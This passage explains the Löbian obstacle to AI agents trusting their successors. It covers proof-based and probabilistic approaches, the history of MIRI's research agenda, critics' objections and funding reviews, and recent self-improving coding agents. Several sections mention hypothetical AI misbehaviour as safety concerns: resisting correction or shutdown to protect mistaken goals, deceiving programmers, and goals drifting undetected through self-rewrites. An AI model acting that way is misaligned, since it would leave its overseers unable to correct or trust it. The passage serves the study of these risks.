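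Handing over control is harder than using an assistant, because the agent has to approve its successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. To let it act, he gives each agent in an endless line a number, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub> and so on, each greater by one than the next. The first agent acts on a proof that the goal is achieved, with κ<sub>1</sub> repetitions of "it is assertible that" in front of the claim. The second agent needs κ<sub>2</sub> repetitions, one fewer, and the first agent adds the missing one when it approves the second's judgement.

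All these agents reason in the same theory, and each can approve the next. But a sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease by one forever. The axioms are consistent only because any proof uses finitely many of them, and a large enough starting number satisfies those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem as posed has a more standard solution.

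### Probabilities in place of truth

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Paul Christiano proposed assigning probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the resulting paper, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

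The paper considers a function P that gives a probability to every sentence in a language that can talk about P itself. For any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b, P must satisfy a reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if P gives φ a probability strictly between two bounds, P is certain that it does so. Take the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If P gave it less than 30%, then by the principle P would be certain that it did. But that is the sentence itself, so its probability would be 100%. If P gave it more than 30%, P would be certain of that too, and the sentence's probability would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 30%.

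P avoids the contradiction because the principle does not apply at the boundary itself. P can therefore represent its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. It assigns probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, or within any narrower range around 30%, yet it assigns a 30% probability to the false claim that the sentence's probability is below 30%.

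Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists, but the proof gives no algorithm for computing it. Yudkowsky thought the result might be a fundamental advance on Tarski's theorem, but said that it did not by itself resolve the Löbian obstacle.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* distinguishes an outer reflection principle, stated about P from outside, from an inner one, which is a sentence in P's own language. P can satisfy the outer principle and assign probability 1 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent. But it must assign probability 0 to the claim that they are coherent and also satisfy the inner principle. This is part of the problem because an agent needs something like that second claim to justify a successor with the same kind of P.

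Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano's system is also subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as systems based on proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows the same for reflective oracles, a simpler device derived from that system. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program queries the oracle, and it sometimes has to answer at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses these oracles in a theory of agents that are part of their environment, gives the example of a program that queries the oracle about what the program will do and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but an answer chosen by a fair coin is not.

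In the oracle version of the button problem, each agent must press the button if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it. Suppose the oracle reports to every agent that a later agent is certain to press. Then no agent has to press, and the report is still consistent with the oracle's definition.

In the discussion of that result, one participant found the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs an infinite future. In a finite universe there is a last agent, which cannot pass the job on. The reply was that a person sees at once that putting the task off for ever will not get the button pressed, even with an infinite future, so the formal systems fail to capture some sound piece of human reasoning. One proposed remedy was to make sufficiently late actions matter very little, as discounting does. However, such an agent would consider it almost as good for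 a civilisation to flourish for some very long time and then die out as for it to last for ever.

### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

A commenter on the tiling draft pointed out that any agent that takes in information is "implicitly self-modifying all the time". Even an agent that never changes its code has to decide how much to trust its future beliefs. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI gave a partial answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). The paper also provided a theory of logical uncertainty for reasoners with limited time, which Yudkowsky had asked for in his 2011 talk.

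Their algorithm gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it each day as it finds more proofs. The probabilities work like prices for a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets them so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the algorithm kept giving a 50% chance that each far-off digit of π was a 7, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting against it. The probability must therefore settle near 10%, unless the digits have some pattern that an efficient program can find.

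Unlike Christiano's P, these probabilities are computable, though the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The algorithm also comes to assign high probability to claims of its theory's consistency without proving them. For example, on day n it assigns a probability to the claim that the theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than 2<sup>n</sup> symbols. If the theory is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows.

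The self-trust result concerns what today's probabilities imply about later ones. Suppose that on day n the algorithm considers a sentence φ and a later day f(n). Roughly, the theorem states that

P<sub>n</sub>(φ, given that P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the algorithm learned today that it would later give φ a probability above 70%, it would now give φ at least about 70%. The sign ≳ allows for a shortfall that vanishes as n grows. The actual theorem smooths the cut-off at p, because a sharp cut-off would fail for self-referential sentences. One example is "on day f(n), the algorithm will give this sentence at most 70%", which is false if the later probability exceeds 70%.

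This gets round Löb's theorem because the algorithm relies on its later probabilities without proving them correct. But it does not yet give an agent that can safely build successors. The guarantee applies in the long run and allows any finite number of mistakes, while a single bad rewrite may be impossible to undo. The theorem also concerns the algorithm's later probabilities, not those of a successor with a different design. The algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences, not to the results of actions. If an agent never builds a certain successor, bets on what that successor would have done never have to pay out, so trading does little to correct their prices.

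### Recent work

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) changes the logic. It reads □P as "the agent believes P" or "the agent knows P" and shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief break down once an agent can form self-referential sentences. The proof of Löb's theorem needs the step from □P to □□P, which here means that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach replaces this step with a weaker condition: an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P.

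That plausibly describes people, who often do not know what they believe. It offers little to a proof-based machine, for which □P → □□P is a fact about proofs rather than an optional assumption. Ahrenbach does not address how to construct successors.

Work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code has gone further, but it uses Löb's theorem instead of avoiding it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have produced a machine-checked version of the central argument. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* derives the bounded form of the theorem from a weaker assumption. Earlier work assumed that the length of a proof verifying another proof grows at most linearly with the length of the original, while this paper assumes only a polynomial bound. These results strengthen the theory of cooperation between programs, but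 they do not let an agent conclude that whatever its successor proves is true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead.

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher who has continued to work on tiling, wrote in a discussion under his post *Seeking Collaborators* that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach", the proof-based version, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious.

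The basic probabilistic argument is simple. Suppose an agent can choose A, which is worth 5, or B, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Either choice has an expected value of 5. A successor that can find out what B is worth will choose B when it is worth 10 and A otherwise, for an average of 7.5. The agent can see that handing over the choice is better without knowing what the successor will choose. More generally, let E be the agent's expectations and E′ the successor's. If the agent expects the successor's estimates to be right on average, then

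E[max<sub>a</sub> E′(U | a)] ≥ max<sub>a</sub> E[E′(U | a)] = max<sub>a</sub> E(U | a).

The left side is the value of letting the successor choose and the right side is the value of the agent's own best choice, with no proof of soundness in either.

The equality plays the role that □P → P played in the proof-based version. It holds only if the agent has good reason to adopt the successor's estimates as its own, which brings back the problem of non-monotonic reasoning from the tiling draft. For example, the equality fails if the agent knows that one of the successor's sensors is broken. The argument also assumes that handing over the choice affects outcomes only through the successor's actions. Suppose a stranger will help the agent only if its code shows that its successor will pay for the help afterwards. Once the help has arrived, a successor that maximises expected utility in the ordinary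 way gains nothing by paying, so the stranger refuses to help. The agent would do better to build a successor that keeps its promises, even though that successor would decide differently from the agent.

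## How the talk became a research agenda, and the dispute over its value

The idea of a document called *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence* may be older than the talk. In his 2012 *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser recalled that it was one of the first things he suggested after joining the institute in April 2011. In late 2011 he drew up a list of problems for researchers who asked what they should work on. It covered safe designs, safe goals and strategy, and included the problem of finding a decision theory that avoids difficulties with Löb's theorem. He credited notes by Yudkowsky, among others, and admitted that the problems were still far from mathematically precise.

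The 2012 proposal was a plan to state the problems precisely. Yudkowsky would spend a month writing blog posts about them, and Muehlhauser would then organise a team to turn the posts into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors. He compared the part he wanted to keep secret to the DNA of a synthesised supervirus. The five problems he named as safe to explain included better versions of Solomonoff induction and economic models of self-improving systems. Trust between an AI and its successor was not among the five, though he said there were several more.

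A set of separate drafts followed in 2013. A workshop in November 2012 had produced Christiano's probabilistic logic, and the tiling draft was the second in a series that reused the name "Open Problems in Friendly AI". A reader's comment on *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (Aaronson, 2013) lists two more drafts from May and June, one on Christiano's logic and one on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. MIRI held a workshop on decision theory in September. But in October, in a conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky said he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps on Facebook.

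Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda more fully in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They also wanted tools specifically for making AI safe rather than intelligent. This was a change from 2011, when Yudkowsky said that most of the knowledge needed was a rigorous understanding of AI in general.

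| Problem in the 2011 talk | Heading in the 2014 agenda | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a rewritten version of oneself | Vingean reflection | The Löbian obstacle became one part of a wider problem, how to reason about smarter agents |
| Probabilities for unsettled mathematical claims | Logical uncertainty | Very little |
| Solomonoff induction with anthropic reasoning and higher-order logic | Realistic world-models | The emphasis moved to agents that are part of the world they predict |
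| Combining causal and mathematical inference | Decision theory | The question became what would follow if a fixed program chose differently |
| A utility function from a model of how a person decides | Value specification | The emphasis moved to systems that learn what to value |
| None | Error-tolerant agent designs | New: agents that do not resist correction |

The agenda's section on world-models replaces hypercomputation, anthropic reasoning and higher-order logic with the difficulty of stating a goal when an AI's picture of the world may change. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond by its atomic structure. If the AI comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, it has to work out what in the new description counts as an atom. The section on error tolerance is the largest addition. Soares and Fallenstein expected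 an AI to protect its goals even where its programmers had got them wrong, and they wanted designs that would accept being shut down or changed.

The talk's influence is easiest to document for reflection. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post announcing Christiano's result, Yudkowsky called the talk the main online description of the problem. The tiling draft then gave a full account, which Soares and Fallenstein cite. For the other headings, the evidence is mostly just a resemblance between the talk and the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of logical uncertainty to logicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and for decision theory they build on a proposal by Wei Dai. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI throughout, so the overlap is not a coincidence, but it could have arisen without the talk.

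### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-head; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) summarized their disagreements. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Amodei asked whether the difficulty of predicting such a complicated system was a reason to try harder for formal guarantees or to give up on them and think statistically.

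If a thousand draws from a barrel had gone well, Yudkowsky would trust statistics to predict the next draw from the same barrel. But a self-improving AI ends up in situations unlike any its programmers tested. He gave the example of an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times, always by getting them to smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it fills the universe with smiling faces, and no one could have predicted this from its record.

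Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. The AI would need a detailed model of people to make them smile, and they thought that an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understands the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers have misunderstood its goal. He also thought that goals were more fragile than beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the rest of the system can detect. But "reality doesn't bite back" if a rewrite changes a tenth of the utility function, so the rest of the system can't detect the error from any observation.

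This is a good reason not to judge an AI's goals by its past behaviour alone, but it does not show that proof is the alternative. Yudkowsky's case for proof was also narrower than it first appeared, because he wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, not about the outside world. He agreed that first-order logic, the usual language of formal theories, fits the world badly, and he expected the AI to use probabilities there. The proofs would show that a rewrite could be expected to improve the AI and that each further rewrite would not add a risk of its own.

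Karnofsky had a different objection. He expected that if these problems turned out to matter, people would solve many of the hardest ones later, with the help of more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might be too little time by then, and that he was not sure anyone could build an AI that was both that helpful and safe. Soares and Fallenstein's rule about problems that nobody can safely leave to an AI supports a similar answer. If an AI has reasons to deceive its programmers, they cannot rely on it to design AIs without such reasons.

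### Steinhardt's objection to the Löbian obstacle

A week later the argument continued in the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013). He had cited Christiano's probabilistic logic as an example of the easy progress available to people who look where others don't. Steinhardt thought that MIRI had oversold the result and that the problem behind it might not matter. People predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs would be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though Rice's theorem shows that no method can settle a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program.

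He sketched how an AI might do the same. Suppose it wants to replace the routine that chooses its actions. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new routine might cause. A computer can easily answer questions about such a finite list. The AI could not analyse every routine this way, but it could choose one that it was able to analyse.

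Fallenstein replied that Rice's theorem was irrelevant, since MIRI did not mind if an AI missed some safe rewrites. Fallenstein objected instead that Steinhardt's method requires detailed knowledge of how the successor works, which an AI could not have about, say, its millionth successor. It would have to rely on general trust in its successors' proofs, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt had also suggested that each modification should come with a proof of its safety, and Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started from this idea.

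Fallenstein was right about the logic, but that did not settle whether a real AI would ever need to reason this way. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a copy of himself running on a computer and trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to its own code. If the copy relied on ordinary careful judgement, Fallenstein argued, it would either end up with different values or stop early because it could not be confident enough in each change. The only way Fallenstein knew to be confident enough was formal proof. Steinhardt thought there was probably a more human kind of reasoning that would be safe enough and would not run into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein considered this possible but unlikely, and doubted that ordinary AI research would find it by default.

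Christiano was more modest, calling his own result plausibly but not obviously significant and agreeing that Muehlhauser had overstated its importance. He still argued that people do reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality. Their ability to reason this way does not explain how they do it, and no formal framework could yet capture it.

Steinhardt mainly complained that MIRI had no concrete examples. Everything he had seen in AI and program verification suggested that the obstacle would not come up. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that run into it, but not a self-rewriting AI in the real world, because nobody knew how to write down any general AI. That is a fair reason, but it left the case for the obstacle's practical importance dependent on a guess about how such an AI would work.

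Another commenter described a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The robot may also rewrite its code, subject to the same veto. The module would presumably let it replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, since it could check that both give the same results. Many useful improvements are of this kind. The Löbian obstacle arises only when the robot tries to rewrite its planner or the module itself.

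Someone also asked why experts had shown so little interest. A person replying on MIRI's behalf said the institute had not yet published on the obstacle in a journal or at a conference, partly because it did not expect experts to care much about strongly self-modifying systems, which were at least 15 years away.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky directed, considered whether this research was worth funding. It reviewed five results that MIRI counted among its best from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflection. Its four technical advisers included Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano, and it also hired eight outside academics. One of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

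The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers mostly did not believe that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

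The paper on reflection, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did better. They implemented a limited form of self-trust in HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs. A reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on any program that updates itself.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It was unsure of its judgement, partly because MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did. Christiano, who had thought about them longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for drawing attention early to the problem of giving AI the right values. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

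The review did not fully assess the line of work that began with the talk. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent papers, preferably by newer staff, so its reviewers did not assess the tiling draft or Christiano's logic. Logical induction was one of the five results, but it was still unpublished and no outside reviewer saw it.

Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One adviser had doubted that the obstacle would matter, because real agents would reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said that building them out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He wanted to understand how any reasoner should handle logical uncertainty. He considered logic the simplest setting for studying this, because mathematicians already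 use it to make precise claims about what programs do. He also thought that rules of thumb did not remove the problem, since an approximation to a method that fails will probably fail too.

The same adviser suggested settling for a long but finite sequence of descending theories. Soares replied that MIRI had no proof-based agents ready to run. He said it was interested in the obstacle as a sign of a gap in the theory of reasoning, which this workaround would not fill.

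This defence differed from Fallenstein's in 2013. Fallenstein had expected a real self-improving AI to use something very much like formal proofs for most of its rewrites, and Soares no longer relied on that prediction. His position is easier to defend but harder to test, because no particular AI design would count against it. He accepted that MIRI chose its problems largely by mathematical intuition, and hoped that a record of solving them, or failing to, would make those intuitions easier to judge.

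Soares and the advisers agreed that people would probably not understand in any principled way how the first smarter-than-human AIs reason. He thought the real disagreement was that he was much more pessimistic than they were about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

### MIRI's later course

In May 2016, before the grant, MIRI added a second agenda, on making safe systems that descend from present-day machine learning, and continued the older one alongside it. The new agenda was one reason Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's research might improve. Open Philanthropy renewed its support the next year with $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*.

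*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a larger change, a turn towards policy and public outreach. MIRI made this change because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problems of alignment in time, given how fast AI was improving. This reasoning applied to technical safety research in general, not only to work on reflection, but it is consistent with the advisers' 2016 warning that the agenda would be of little use if deep learning led to advanced AI first.

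### Self-improvement without proof

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he was scared of a kind of system that mutates its policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whatever worked best the last thousand times. He was most nervous if those policies also controlled how the system modified itself. Steinhardt replied that something so blind "would just not work very well".

Twelve years later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presented a system of roughly this type. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming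 tasks and keeps it if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later improvement may build on it.

Over 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse. These results count only partly against Steinhardt's prediction, because the machine reads about its failures and reasons about how to fix them rather than making changes blindly.

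Zhang and colleagues gave up on proof because they thought most changes could not, in practice, be proven beneficial, not because of Löb's theorem. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Even an agent that fully trusted its successor's logic would have this problem.

The machine also cannot change its language model, or the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. In this respect it resembles the fixed prover proposed in 2011. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two designs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. That is closer to Yudkowsky's original question, but this machine measures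 descendants only after building them, which would be too late if one of them were dangerous.

The argument that testing makes the Löbian obstacle irrelevant predates all of these systems. A commenter under Muehlhauser's 2013 post pointed to a design that tests its offspring in simulation and so does not need to prove anything about how they reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence for this view when the aim is to write better code, because bad code fails tests. It is much weaker evidence when the aim is to keep an AI's goals intact, because an agent whose goals had changed might score just as well as before on a programming benchmark.

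Nobody seems to have argued outright that such systems make the obstacle more pressing. Moser and colleagues come closest, relating it to the limits they prove for any automatic test of rewrites. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* takes the middle position that the obstacle limits self-improvement without preventing it. According to the paper, the system has too crude a model of how it works, which causes both the failure of self-trust and the tendency of test-driven improvement to level off. If that is right, more testing will not be enough unless the system also has a better model of its own reasoning.
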